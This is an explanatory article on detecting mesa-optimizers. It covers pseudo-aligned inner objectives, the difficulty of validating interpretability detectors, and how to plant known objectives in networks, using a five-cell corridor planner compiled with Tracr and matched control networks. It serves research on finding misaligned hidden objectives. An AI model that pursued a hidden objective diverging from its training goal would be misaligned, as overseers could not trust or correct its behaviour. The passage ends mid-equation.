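# Planting known inner objectives in neural networks to test methods for detecting mesa-optimizers

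## What an inner optimizer is and why detectors need a known answer

To train a neural network, a learning algorithm adjusts its weights, often billions of numbers, until the network scores well on a criterion that its developers chose. The developers do not write the procedure that the trained network runs, and in most cases they do not know what it is. The network may have learned to optimize by search, which means that it scores several options for a given input and outputs the best one. AI safety researchers call such a network a mesa-optimizer, and they worry about it because the score inside the network need not match the training criterion. They have several methods that might find a mesa-optimizer or read its internal objective. To test these methods, researchers can build networks in which they have placed the search and the objective themselves, and then see what the methods find.

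The term "mesa-optimizer" comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The learning algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, is itself an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. The paper calls this algorithm the base optimizer and the criterion by which it selects weights the base objective. If the trained network is also an optimizer, it is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" as the opposite of "meta"), and the criterion in its own search is the mesa-objective. The term refers to the whole network running a certain kind of algorithm, not to a smaller agent inside it.

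Humans are a familiar example of an inner optimizer. Evolution is the base optimizer, and genetic fitness is roughly the base objective. Most organisms, such as plants, follow fixed heuristics, but human brains plan. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), they plan for things like pleasure, love and curiosity. A couple who decide not to have children may be pursuing their own objectives very competently while doing badly on evolution's. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an evocative analogy and do not expect it to hold up under intense scrutiny.

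Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by the algorithm inside it. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle but runs no search; the person who designed the cap did the searching. An observer can still describe the cap as if it had an objective. They call the objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimize its behavioral objective, and define it as whatever perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover (inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain a system's actions). Arguably everything has a behavioral objective, but it can be uninformative, as the bottle cap's is simply to behave like a bottle cap. This is a problem for detectors, which are methods for deciding whether a network contains an optimizer or what its objective is, because a detector that infers objectives from behaviour will produce one for any system.

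The definition is also narrower than the ordinary meaning of "optimize". The essay *Selection vs Control* points out that the definition covers selection processes, which search among candidates, but not control processes such as thermostats.

### Search and stored responses

Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that learns to get through mazes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. In every training maze the doors happen to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent might go to a blue door, or it might go just as skilfully to a red object. If the agent is a mesa-optimizer and heads for the red object, they call it pseudo-aligned, because its objective agreed with the base objective on the training data but differs from it elsewhere.

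The agent's internal workings can vary too. One network might hold a map of the maze, trace possible paths, and pick one that ends at something red. Another might have only a large stock of learned reactions, such as "red patch on the left, turn left". Both reach the door in the training mazes, and both could well end up at the red object in a simple maze with blue doors. Training cannot separate them, because the training score depends only on a network's outputs. Harder mazes would help somewhat to tell them apart, since a stock of reactions ought to fail where finding the route takes a long calculation. But a large enough stock rarely fails, and a planner that looks only a few steps ahead fails too.

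Why would training ever produce the planner? For tic-tac-toe it has no need to, since a few simple rules give perfect play. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to pay off when situations vary a lot, and they sketch the reason with a toy model. Suppose an environment comes in $N$ kinds, each of which needs its own policy. Training supplies $P$ bits of optimization, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. Building a network that can do $x$ bits of search for itself costs $f(x)$ of them, and the remainder spreads over the $N$ kinds. Each kind then receives

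$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits in total, and the model assumes that the base optimizer picks the $x$ that makes this largest. As $N$ grows, the fraction shrinks and $x$ dominates. If each extra bit of internal search costs more than the last, and the budget $P$ allows it, the best $x$ lies where $f'(x) = N$, so a more varied environment justifies paying more for search. Hubinger and colleagues are frank that the model makes many questionable assumptions. They also expect a preference for short programs to favour search (a general maze-solver takes less space to describe than every turn of one very long maze) and a penalty on running time to favour stored heuristics.

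Real networks may well mix optimization with heuristics. The Alignment Forum essay *clarifying mesa optimization* compares them to a chess grandmaster with one second to move. The grandmaster probably runs no real tree search in that second, but years of slower searching have shaped the heuristics that pick the move. The essay argues that current architectures are poorly suited to repeating one clean procedure many times, so optimization will emerge gradually, with no clear point at which a network starts optimizing. If that is right, there may be no sharp answer to whether many ordinary networks contain an optimizer, which is a reason to test detectors first on networks where there is one.

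### Agents, transformers and tools for looking inside

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each time step $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$, receives a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$ and moves to a new state. Its policy, $\pi$, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value function gives the total reward the agent can expect from a state onwards if it follows that policy. In the notation of *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025),

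$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, usually slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35.

A world model is the part of an agent that represents what each action leads to. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists it as optional, because model-free methods find good policies without one. An agent that has learned accurate values for its actions can take the action with the highest value without comparing possible futures. A planner works out where different actions lead and scores the results before the agent acts. So neither a stored value nor a world model is enough on its own to prove that a network plans.

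Many of the networks in question are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which may be pieces of words or squares of a board, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set it out, each layer updates that list in two steps:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

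The attention step moves information between positions. Each position takes in a mixture of information from the positions it can draw on, in proportions that it computes. The MLP, a small ordinary network, then processes each position separately. If each square of a maze is one token, information about one square can reach another only through attention. Both steps add to each position's list of numbers instead of replacing it, so researchers picture the list as a channel that every layer reads from and writes to, and call it the residual stream. The numbers a network computes for a particular input are its activations, while its weights stay the same from one input to the next.

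A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. In the simplest case it computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the activation vector, $W$ and $b$ are learned in training, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. A probe might recover every square's distance from the exit with high accuracy even if the network never uses distance. Barez and colleagues stress this limit, which arises because a network can carry leftover information that its later layers ignore.

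An intervention tests whether the network uses the information it appears to encode. The researcher changes some activations or weights and checks whether behaviour changes as predicted, for example by overwriting whatever seems to encode the red object's position and watching where the agent goes. A null result doesn't rule out that the network uses this information, because a second pathway may also carry it.

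### The validation problem

Suppose a probe and some interventions suggest that a maze network plans its way to red objects. If the network was trained in the ordinary way, there is no known answer to check that claim against. Hubinger and colleagues warned in 2019 that researchers would struggle to tell whether any particular network is a mesa-optimizer, because neural networks are hard to interpret and "optimizer" has no precise general definition. Researchers have since described a network trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban as a mesa-optimizer, but that description is only as reliable as the methods behind it. The problem isn't limited to optimizers. Sun and Toneva (2026) observe in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that mechanistic interpretability has no precise notion of a valid interpretation.

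Bad interpretations of a neural network often look plausible. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a neuroscience study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparently significant responses. The paper describes a similar test on a copy of the language model BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing. When this network processed 300 sentences from the film site IMDb, parts of its activations correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment with nontrivial accuracy. A standard correction for testing many hypotheses at once removes these spurious correlations, but it does not remove effects that are large compared with chance yet no larger than what the same method finds in a randomized network. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) similarly reports that a method for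 inferring semantic properties scored high even on random or corrupted features.

Interventions are a stricter test than probes, but they can also fail to identify the algorithm a network uses. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits (sub-networks) that each replicated one small network's behaviour with zero error. It also found several different algorithms that each matched the network's internal computation perfectly under causal tests, so fit alone could not show which circuit or algorithm was the true one.

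*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it. An explanation such as "The model is deciding to soften the bad news" can seem plausible to a reader and still be false of the computation. Running a detector on a randomized network meets this standard because it can expose false alarms, and it is easy to run. However, it cannot show that the detector would find a planner if there were one.

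### What a planted objective adds

A planted objective is one that the experimenter puts into a network and records in advance. The record provides the known answer that tests of detectors otherwise lack. If the recorded objective is "red objects" and the detector returns "doors", the detector is wrong, however plausible its explanation. With enough networks, some containing a planner and some not, the experimenter can count both misses and false alarms.

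In neuroscience, Jonas and Kording (2017) also tested methods on a system that was already understood. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they applied popular methods of analysing brain data to a classic computer chip. They chose the chip because people understand it at every level, whereas with a brain nobody could tell whether the insights were correct. In machine learning, *InterpBench* (2024) is a set of transformers with known circuits, which lets researchers measure how accurately a method finds them. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, list such ground truth as one way to validate an explanation, but warn that relying on small toy models may encourage methods that fail on realistic ones. Barez and colleagues still count shared benchmarks with known mechanisms as an open problem.

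How certain an experimenter can be of the answer depends on how they put it into the network. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles a written program directly into a transformer's weights, so the network runs that program by construction. An experimenter who instead trains a network towards an objective knows only what they intended it to learn, and the network can learn something else, as in the red doors example.

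The known answer must include both whether the network contains an optimizer and, if so, what that optimizer's objective is. A method can get either one right and the other wrong. For the maze network that runs on a stock of reactions, inverse reinforcement learning might return "reach red things", which describes its behaviour well and may even predict it in new mazes, but the network does no search. For the network that traces out paths, a detector could find clear signs that it compares routes without revealing whether it scores them by doors or by redness, because both criteria favour the same routes in the training mazes.

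One commenter on *clarifying mesa optimization* was only somewhat interested in how much mesa-optimization is going on, and more interested in what kinds of cognitive work a system does and towards what ends. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two safety problems: a system may run a powerful search that its programmers never intended, and a search that they did accept may serve the wrong objective. This distinction matters for testing detectors because a method that is merely good at guessing objectives from behaviour can pass for a detector of optimizers unless the test includes networks that behave purposefully but have no mesa-objective.

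## Specifying the planner, the objective and the matched controls

### A five-cell corridor

A very small task can show what an experimenter has to decide before building anything. A corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5. The agent starts in cell 3 and moves one cell left or right at each step, and the episode ends when it enters cell 1 or cell 5. In training, a green tile and an exit are always in the same end cell, sometimes cell 1 and sometimes cell 5. In testing, the green tile is in cell 1 and the exit is in cell 5.

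The base objective is to reach the exit. The planted objective is to reach green, with a reward of 1 for entering the green cell, 0 for anything else, and a discount factor of 0.9. The discount ensures that cells 2, 3 and 4 each have exactly one best action, because every wasted pair of steps multiplies the score by 0.81. Without it, an agent could step right to cell 4, return to green in cell 1 and score as much as if it had gone straight there, so the objective would not determine the first move.

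Training needs both layouts. If green and the exit were always in cell 1, an agent that always went left would get a perfect score, and in the test it would be mistaken for one that seeks green.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar design with agents trained in the ordinary way. The agents learn to pursue one object, or two in sequence, and then face environments that contain two objects. The result is how often an agent picks each object, since its choice may vary between runs.

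### Inputs on which the objectives disagree

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a formal test for whether a layout can separate two objectives. They call a layout a level, $\theta$, and compare a true goal $R$ (here, the exit) with a proxy goal $\tilde{R}$ (here, green). A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal:

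$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

Both training layouts of the corridor meet this condition. A level is "possibly $C$-distinguishing" if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return on the true goal. Suppose the exit also gives a reward of 1, with a discount factor of 0.9. In the test layout, a green-seeker gets nothing from the exit while the best policy gets 0.9, so the layout is possibly $C$-distinguishing for any $C$ below 0.9.

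Abdel Sadek and colleagues want to prevent agents from learning the proxy. They prove that when distinguishing levels are rare enough in training, a policy can be nearly optimal in training and still pursue the proxy once those levels become common. Someone planting an objective wants distinguishing levels for the test, but "possibly" is too weak a condition for that purpose. In a corridor with an exit in cell 5 and no green tile, every policy scores zero on green. Even walking away from the exit is therefore optimal for green, so the layout counts as distinguishing, but a green-seeker might do anything there. It is safer to require that the best actions for the two objectives never overlap. The test layout satisfies this in all three inner cells, where left is the only best move for green and right is the only best move for the exit.

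### What to write down

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the clearest reason to record the search separately from the objective. It defines a planner as a function $p$ that turns a reward function $R$ into a policy, $p(R) = \pi$, so the term covers the agent's biases as well as its search. For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, some planner turns $R$ into $\pi$, because there is always an "indifferent" planner that ignores the reward and outputs $\pi$.

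Less degenerate pairs are also ambiguous, because if $(p, R)$ explains a policy, so does the pair with both signs reversed. A network that scores green at +1 and picks the highest-scoring route makes the same moves as one that scores green at −1 and picks the lowest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not help, because the reversed pair is about as simple as the original and the degenerate pairs are among the simplest. The record therefore needs to include the selection rule as well as the reward. Otherwise, a detector that correctly reports "this network assigns a negative score to green" could be marked wrong.

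The search entry should state which options the network compares, how far ahead it looks and how it chooses among them. For the corridor, one adequate procedure is to list all eight sequences of three moves, follow each until it reaches an end cell or runs out, add up the discounted reward, and output the first move of the best sequence. Three moves are necessary because cell 4 is three steps from cell 1, and a planner that looked only two steps ahead would score left and right equally from cell 4.

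The world model needs its own entry. In the corridor it is short: left lowers the cell number by one, right raises it by one, and the end cells are final. But suppose a network seeks green and its world model wrongly assumes that the green tile is always at the exit, as it was throughout training. In the test the network walks to cell 5, as an exit-seeker would, although its objective is still green. Hubinger and colleagues call this suboptimality alignment, meaning that an agent with the wrong objective behaves well because of a mistake. Their example is a cleaning robot that wants as little stuff as possible to exist and believes that the dirt it cleans up is destroyed.

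*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses the same difficulty in a model with nothing planted in it. It decodes a map of a grid world from the activations of the language model GPT-OSS-20B, then judges the model's moves against both that map and the real grid. If the world model is planted, the experimenter can also check the decoded map against it.

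The last entry, location, lists the layers and activations that carry the position of green, the predicted cells, the scores and the chosen move. The experimenter can use it to tell whether a detector read the objective from the scores or inferred it from the input.

### How firmly the experimenter knows it

The strongest kind of knowledge is exact by construction. Lindner and colleagues' compiler Tracr gives each variable in a program its own subspace of the residual stream and reserves that subspace through the whole network. It also assigns each operation to a layer, so the location entries can be filled in without further analysis.

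Tracr approximates numerical functions with straight-line pieces, so a computed score may be slightly off. A more serious problem is that its MLPs act as lookup tables when their inputs and outputs are categories. If a programmer wrote the corridor agent as a single function from "cell and position of green" to "move", the compiled network would behave like a planner without containing one. To get a planner, the programmer has to write a program that searches.

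AI models can now write weights directly as well. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write small control networks without any training. On four of five tasks, they beat networks that a standard reinforcement learning algorithm had trained for 100,000 steps. All the written networks turned out to implement known textbook controllers, but weights from an AI model have a known design only once somebody has worked out what they do.

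A weaker kind of knowledge comes from enforcing a design during training. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced the method, interchange intervention training. The experimenter starts with a program $M^H$ and assigns each of its variables $V^H$ to some part $\Pi(V^H)$ of the network $M^L$. Training then runs the network on a base input $b$ while overwriting that part with the activations it would have on a source input $s$. The network pays a penalty if its output differs from what the program outputs under the same swap:

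$$\sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(\mathrm{IntInv}(M^H, b, s, V^H),\; \mathrm{IntInv}(M^L, b, s, \Pi(V^H))\big).$$

In the corridor, the base input might have green in cell 1 and the source input might have it in cell 5. Swapping only the activations assigned to green's position should then make the network go right.

This loss does not constrain the parts of the network that have no assigned variable, so they can still do some of the computation. *InterpBench* adds a second penalty that applies whenever a swap in those parts changes the output. Its main models reached 100% on both tests on validation data. Setting unassigned parts to zero still changed some outputs, which may mean that the recorded circuits are not entirely accurate, or that zeroing is a poor test, as many researchers think.

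Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured the error for ten of the *InterpBench* circuits. They replaced the signals from everything outside each circuit with activations from other prompts, then compared the answers with the intact model's. Agreement on new prompts ranged from 97.33% to 100%. That is good enough for most purposes, but the figure depends on the replacement, which can also change which circuit scores better. On one task, a standard score ranked the worse of two circuits higher in 1.1% of comparisons involving the known circuit when the replacements came from other prompts, and in 71.7% when they were zeros. The record should therefore state which intervention was used to measure each error rate.

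The weakest kind of record is one that researchers partly recover by studying the network afterwards. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analysed the Sokoban network that they describe as a mesa-optimizer. They sorted its 96 internal channels by function but could not label 21 of them. Wiping the stored memory of the 59 channels that seemed to hold the plan cut the solve rate by 57.6%, but wiping the other 37 still cut it by 10.5%. In a talk on this work, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the researchers say they can identify the network's plans, its world model and "sort of a value function". The objective is therefore the vaguest part of the record, even though it is the part most needed for checking a detector. If a detector's result differed from the researchers' account of the objective, either could be wrong.

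A network that was only rewarded for reaching green also belongs here, because its planner entry stays blank until someone examines its internals. The experimenter can't copy the entry from another network trained on the same task, because each record holds for only one set of weights. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 30 small recurrent networks that had all learned the same task to 100% accuracy. The smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

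### The comparison set

A single planted network can show that a detector sometimes gives the right answer. To find out why it did, the experimenter needs other networks that each differ from the first in one respect.

| Network | How it chooses | Objective | First move in the test | Detector error it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Compares routes forwards | Green | Left | Missing a planner |
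| Other objective | Compares routes forwards | Exit | Right | Giving a favourite answer |
| Other planner | Works backwards from green | Green | Left | Recognising only one kind of search |
| Lookup table | Retrieves a stored move | None | Left | Inferring a planner from behaviour |

The network with the other objective guards against lucky guesses. If every network in the test sought green, a detector that always answered "green" would have a perfect score. Claude gave this kind of constant answer when Kundu asked it which language each of three small text models had been trained on. It answered "English" in all 15 runs, though only one of the three was trained on English.

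The network with the other planner spreads value outwards from the green tile, shrinking it by the discount at each cell, then moves to the neighbour with the higher value. It makes the same moves as the target. If a detector finds a planner in the target but not in this network, it has probably learned to recognise lists of routes rather than planning in general. Trained networks can also plan in both directions, as the Sokoban network does when it extends its plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the target squares.

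The lookup table is the hardest control for a detector to pass, and for a task this small it is among the easiest to build. The three inner cells and four ways to place green and the exit give twelve entries, and the experimenter can check all of them against the target. The table should reproduce the target's output numbers as well as its moves, or a detector could tell the two networks apart by differences in those numbers. When both match, a detector that sees only behaviour must classify the two networks the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them.

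He and colleagues demonstrate this limit with a recurrent network and a feed-forward chain whose outputs have identical probabilities at a chosen delay, so no number of trials that record only inputs and outputs at that delay can tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gave the same odds after about four trials.

Interventions can also separate the target from the table. Changing the target's reward from green to the exit flips its moves in all three inner cells of the test layout at once. The table implements Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent planner and has no reward to change, so flipping the same three moves takes three separate edits. Hubinger and colleagues likewise hold that a model that learns the output for each input independently will never be a mesa-optimizer.

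In the corridor, a real network might learn neither a search nor a table, just the rule "move towards green", which matches the target on all twelve inputs. That is probably a reason to add the rule as a further control. In larger tasks, where a short rule fails and a full table would be impossibly big, researchers have to look for controls elsewhere, for instance among chess networks that play without external search. They may believe that such a network contains no planner, but they don't know it.

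The controls also have to come from the same process as the target, with the same number of layers and the same width. *How to train your model organism* (2026) sets a standard for model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make to show some property. Their text and activations should carry no obvious, unrealistic signals compared with the original model. Controls, likewise, should carry no such signals compared with the target. Most weights in a Tracr network are zero, so by counting zeros a detector could perfectly separate a compiled target from a lookup table made by ordinary training.

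Randomized networks are still worth including, and they can be only partly randomized. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests resetting a single block of a network or using a half-trained copy, among other variants. Resetting only the part of the target that scores routes would destroy its objective but leave its world model intact. If a detector still answered "green" after that reset, its answer would be coming from something other than the objective.

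The experimenter should also decide what counts as a correct answer before running any detector. Kundu wrote down the accepted wordings, the rule for marking an answer correct and the number of attempts before the first query of each experiment. For the corridor, "reach the green tile" is correct. "Reach cell 1" predicts every move in the test but is wrong, because it fails in the training layout where green is in cell 5. "Green is worth 2" should also count as correct, since doubling a reward leaves the agent's preferences unchanged.

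## Writing a planner directly into transformer weights

An experimenter who wants a planner of known design can write it as a program, using only operations that a transformer can perform, and compile the program into weights. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced a language for such programs called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language). A RASP program takes a sequence of tokens and their positions, and each operation yields a new sequence of the same length or a grid that relates pairs of positions. For the five-cell corridor, each token can represent one cell and its contents: nothing, the green tile, the exit, or both.

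An elementwise operation changes each position separately, as an MLP does. For instance, "1 if the token is green, otherwise 0" turns the test layout into [1, 0, 0, 0, 0]. *Select* checks a condition on every pair of positions and stores the results in a square grid, so it can mark, for each position, the one to its left. *Aggregate* then gives each position the average of the values at the positions marked for it. If those values are 10 and 20, the position receives 15, and if only its left neighbour is marked, it receives that neighbour's value unchanged. A select and an aggregate together correspond to one attention head.

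RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because an ordinary transformer runs each of its layers exactly once. A planner in RASP therefore has a fixed depth. The programmer has to write out each round of the search, and each round uses its own layers.

### The corridor planner as a program

Value iteration is a standard planning method that fits this format well. It gives every cell a value of 0 and then updates all the cells together in sweeps. In each sweep, a cell takes the score of its better move:

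$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_{s' \in \{s-1,\; s+1\}} \big[\, r(s') + 0.9\, V_k(s') \,\big].$$

Here $r(s')$ is the planted reward for entering cell $s'$, and the end cells keep a value of 0 because the episode stops there.

In the test layout, with green in cell 1, the first sweep gives $V(2) = 1$ and leaves cells 3 and 4 at 0, since neither is next to green. The second sweep gives $V(3) = 0.9$, the third gives $V(4) = 0.81$, and further sweeps change nothing. In cell 3, moving left then scores $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ and moving right scores $0.9 \times 0.81 = 0.729$, so the planner goes left. This planner is the network in the earlier comparison set that works backwards from green.

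The program is simplest if it stores one number per cell, the score for entering it, $u(s) = r(s) + 0.9\,V(s)$. In each sweep, a cell reads its two neighbours' scores and multiplies the larger one by 0.9. The end cells need an exception because their scores must not change. One solution is to have each end cell read its own score twice, and to make the result 1 instead of 0.9 when both scores read are 1. This doesn't affect the inner cells, which never read two 1s because only one end of the corridor is green.

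### Compiling it with Tracr

Weiss and colleagues' tool calculates how many layers and heads a RASP program needs, and Lindner and colleagues' compiler, Tracr, produces the weights. Tracr accepts a slightly narrower version of RASP that doesn't allow conditions joined by "and" or "or" inside a select, but the corridor program doesn't need them. Compilation has six steps, described here as they would apply to the corridor.

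1. Tracr traces the program into a graph that runs from the tokens and positions to the chosen move, with one node for each operation.
2. It lists the values that each node can take. The reward is 0 or 1. After one sweep a score can be 0, 0.9 or 1, and each later sweep adds one more possibility, up to 0, 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1.
3. It translates each node separately. Elementwise operations become MLPs, and each select with its aggregate becomes an attention head. "Keep the larger and multiply by 0.9" becomes a lookup table with an entry for every pair of scores.
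4. It assigns the parts to layers, using the longest path from the input to each node, so that every part comes after whatever it depends on.
5. It gives each variable its own subspace of the residual stream and stacks the parts into a network.
6. It writes out the weight matrices for a standard transformer, except that it leaves out the normalisation steps that transformers usually have between layers.

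Attention in a real transformer cannot be all or nothing, so Tracr multiplies the attention scores by 100 by default, which puts almost all the weight on the marked positions. It also requires a special token at the start of every input, which a head attends to when no positions are marked.

The corridor program, worked out by hand, needs five blocks, each with one attention layer and one MLP. The last column shows the contents of the residual stream in the test layout.

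| Block | Attention | MLP | Scores for entering cells 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Idle | Writes 1 for green, 0 for anything else | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | Fetches both neighbours' scores | First sweep | 1, 0.9, 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | Fetches both neighbours' scores | Second sweep | 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0, 0 |
| 4 | Fetches both neighbours' scores | Third sweep | 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729, 0 |
| 5 | Fetches both neighbours' scores | Picks the side with the larger score | Left in cells 2, 3 and 4 |

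The attention layer in block 1 does nothing and is there only because a Tracr network always begins with one. The network computes a move for every inner cell at once, and the experimenter reads the move for the agent's cell.

The record's location entries follow from the table. The reward is in the MLP of block 1, in the entries that map "green" and "green and exit" to 1. To build the control network that seeks the exit, the programmer changes only the entries for "green" and "exit". The world model is in the attention heads, which determine which cells are next to each other. The discount is in the MLPs of blocks 2 to 4, and the choice between moves is in the MLP of block 5.

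Although every MLP here is a lookup table, this model differs from the stored-response control because its tables hold only arithmetic. Only the reward entries refer to green, and no table links a layout to a move. The intervention that distinguishes a planner from a table of stored moves therefore works here too. Overwriting the scores after block 1, so that cell 5 has 1 and cell 1 has 0, flips all three moves.

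The third sweep never affects a move. Without it, an agent in cell 3 would compare 0.9 with 0 rather than with 0.729 and would still go left, and the moves in cells 2 and 4 depend on scores that were already final. Two sweeps and the last comparison cover three moves, which is as far ahead as the corridor requires. A detector that measures how parts of the network affect moves will therefore probably miss block 4, while one that examines scores will find it. The experimenter needs to decide beforehand whether missing block 4 counts as an error.

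Tracr could also compile the target network, which compares routes forwards, if the input had one token for each of the eight routes. At each token, the network would trace that route and score it. A RASP program can then count how many other routes score higher than each one, and the best routes have a count of zero. Several may tie, but the discount ensures that they all start with the same move. However, in step 3 Tracr merges consecutive elementwise operations into one. If the network traces each route using only consecutive elementwise operations, Tracr could merge them into a single table from routes to scores. The record would then describe steps that the network does not take. Tracr cannot merge the sweeps of value iteration in this way, because attention separates them.

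The method is wasteful. It gives each possible score its own dimension, so the corridor program needs at least 44 numbers per token on top of the input. The table in block 5 has 25 entries, but only eight are used when exactly one end of the corridor is green.

### Compilers and constructions with loops

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) presents a compiler that removes both of these restrictions. In an ALTA network all the layers share the same weights, so the programmer writes a step once and the network repeats it until a stopping condition holds. A corridor planner would need only one copy of the sweep, and a longer corridor would just take more passes. ALTA also stores each MLP as a list of rules instead of a full table. Its program for SCAN, a benchmark of commands such as "jump twice", can take 512 layers to run. It needs fewer than 2,000 hidden MLP units, even though its variables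 have more than $10^{60}$ possible combinations of values.

Sharing weights changes the record. In the Tracr planner, each sweep has its own block, whereas in an ALTA planner all sweeps use the same weights and are distinguished only by pass number. A detector that examined only the weights would find one sweep, and it could not determine how far ahead the network plans unless it also found the stopping condition.

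One of ALTA's example programs works much like the corridor planner. It determines whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even or odd number of ones by passing a running answer one position along at each layer, much as value spreads outwards from the green tile. When Shaw and colleagues trained transformers on this task in the usual way, the networks instead behaved more like a program that counts all the ones in a single step and then checks whether the total is even. They failed on strings with more ones than they had seen in training. The step-by-step program needs 7 rules and the counting program needs 31, so training did not favour the shorter set of rules. This is some evidence against Hubinger and colleagues' expectation that a preference for short programs would favour search, although parity is not a planning task and the number of rules is only one way to measure length.

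Shaw and colleagues also tried a method between compiling and ordinary training. They ran the program, recorded the value of every variable at every layer, and trained the MLPs to reproduce those values, while compiling the remaining weights. The network handled strings longer than any in its training data when it used relative positions, which encode where tokens are relative to each other but not their place in the string. The same procedure could produce a corridor planner whose MLPs were trained by gradient descent.

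Transformers can also run well-known search algorithms, as *Simulation of Graph Algorithms with Looped Transformers* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2024) proves. The paper uses a transformer that feeds its output back in as input until a stop flag switches on. Some of its attention heads multiply by a matrix that records which points of a graph are connected. The paper constructs one network for breadth-first search, which explores every point one step from the start, then every point two steps away, and so on. It constructs another for Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest paths when connections have different lengths. Each network has 17 layers and 3 attention heads, and its number of weights stays the same however large the graph is.

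In practice, numerical precision limits the size of the graph. A ReLU network (whose basic unit, $\phi(x)$, outputs $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise) cannot make a perfectly sharp comparison, so the construction approximates "$a$ is less than $b$" by

$$\frac{\phi(b-a) - \phi(b-a-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}.$$

This gives exactly 1 if $b$ exceeds $a$ by at least $\varepsilon$, exactly 0 if $b$ is no larger than $a$, and a value in between otherwise. In cell 3 of the corridor, the two scores differ by 0.171, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 works well. In a much longer corridor with green in cell 1, the gap in cell 30 is just under 0.01, and the comparison starts to give values between 0 and 1.

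The number of points in the graph is also limited, because the construction labels each one with an angle on a circle. If $\hat\delta$ is the smallest angle it can represent, it can label at most $2\pi/\hat\delta$ points. Its if-then steps also work only for numbers up to some maximum $\Omega$. The theorem for Dijkstra's algorithm therefore covers graphs with on the order of $1/\hat\delta$ points and a diameter of order $\Omega\varepsilon$. Beyond those limits, the network may give a wrong answer or never stop.

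These networks search, but they have no objective in the sense needed here. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the distance from the start to every other point without treating any of them as a goal. To plant a goal, an experimenter would have to add something like the reward entries in block 1 of the corridor planner and a step that picks a destination by reward and distance.

Other constructions resemble parts of the corridor planner. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) proves that a transformer can carry out a step of value iteration. In *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026), each transformer layer updates a value estimate once, but these updates evaluate a given policy and do not compare actions. *Loom* (2026) describes a network that uses the same weights for every program and holds the program in its state. A planner and a lookup table run on Loom would therefore have identical weights, and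 only a detector that examined the state could tell them apart.

### Compressing a compiled network

The zeros in a compiled network's weights can give it away, and so can the separate dimensions for each variable. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by squeezing the residual stream from $D$ dimensions into a smaller number, $d$. They froze the compiled weights and trained a single $D \times d$ matrix $W$, which the network applies whenever it writes to the stream, and whose transpose it applies whenever it reads. Training minimised

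$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{loss}\big(f(x), \hat f_W(x)\big) + \sum_i \big(h_i(x) - \hat h_{W,i}(x)\big)^2\Big],$$

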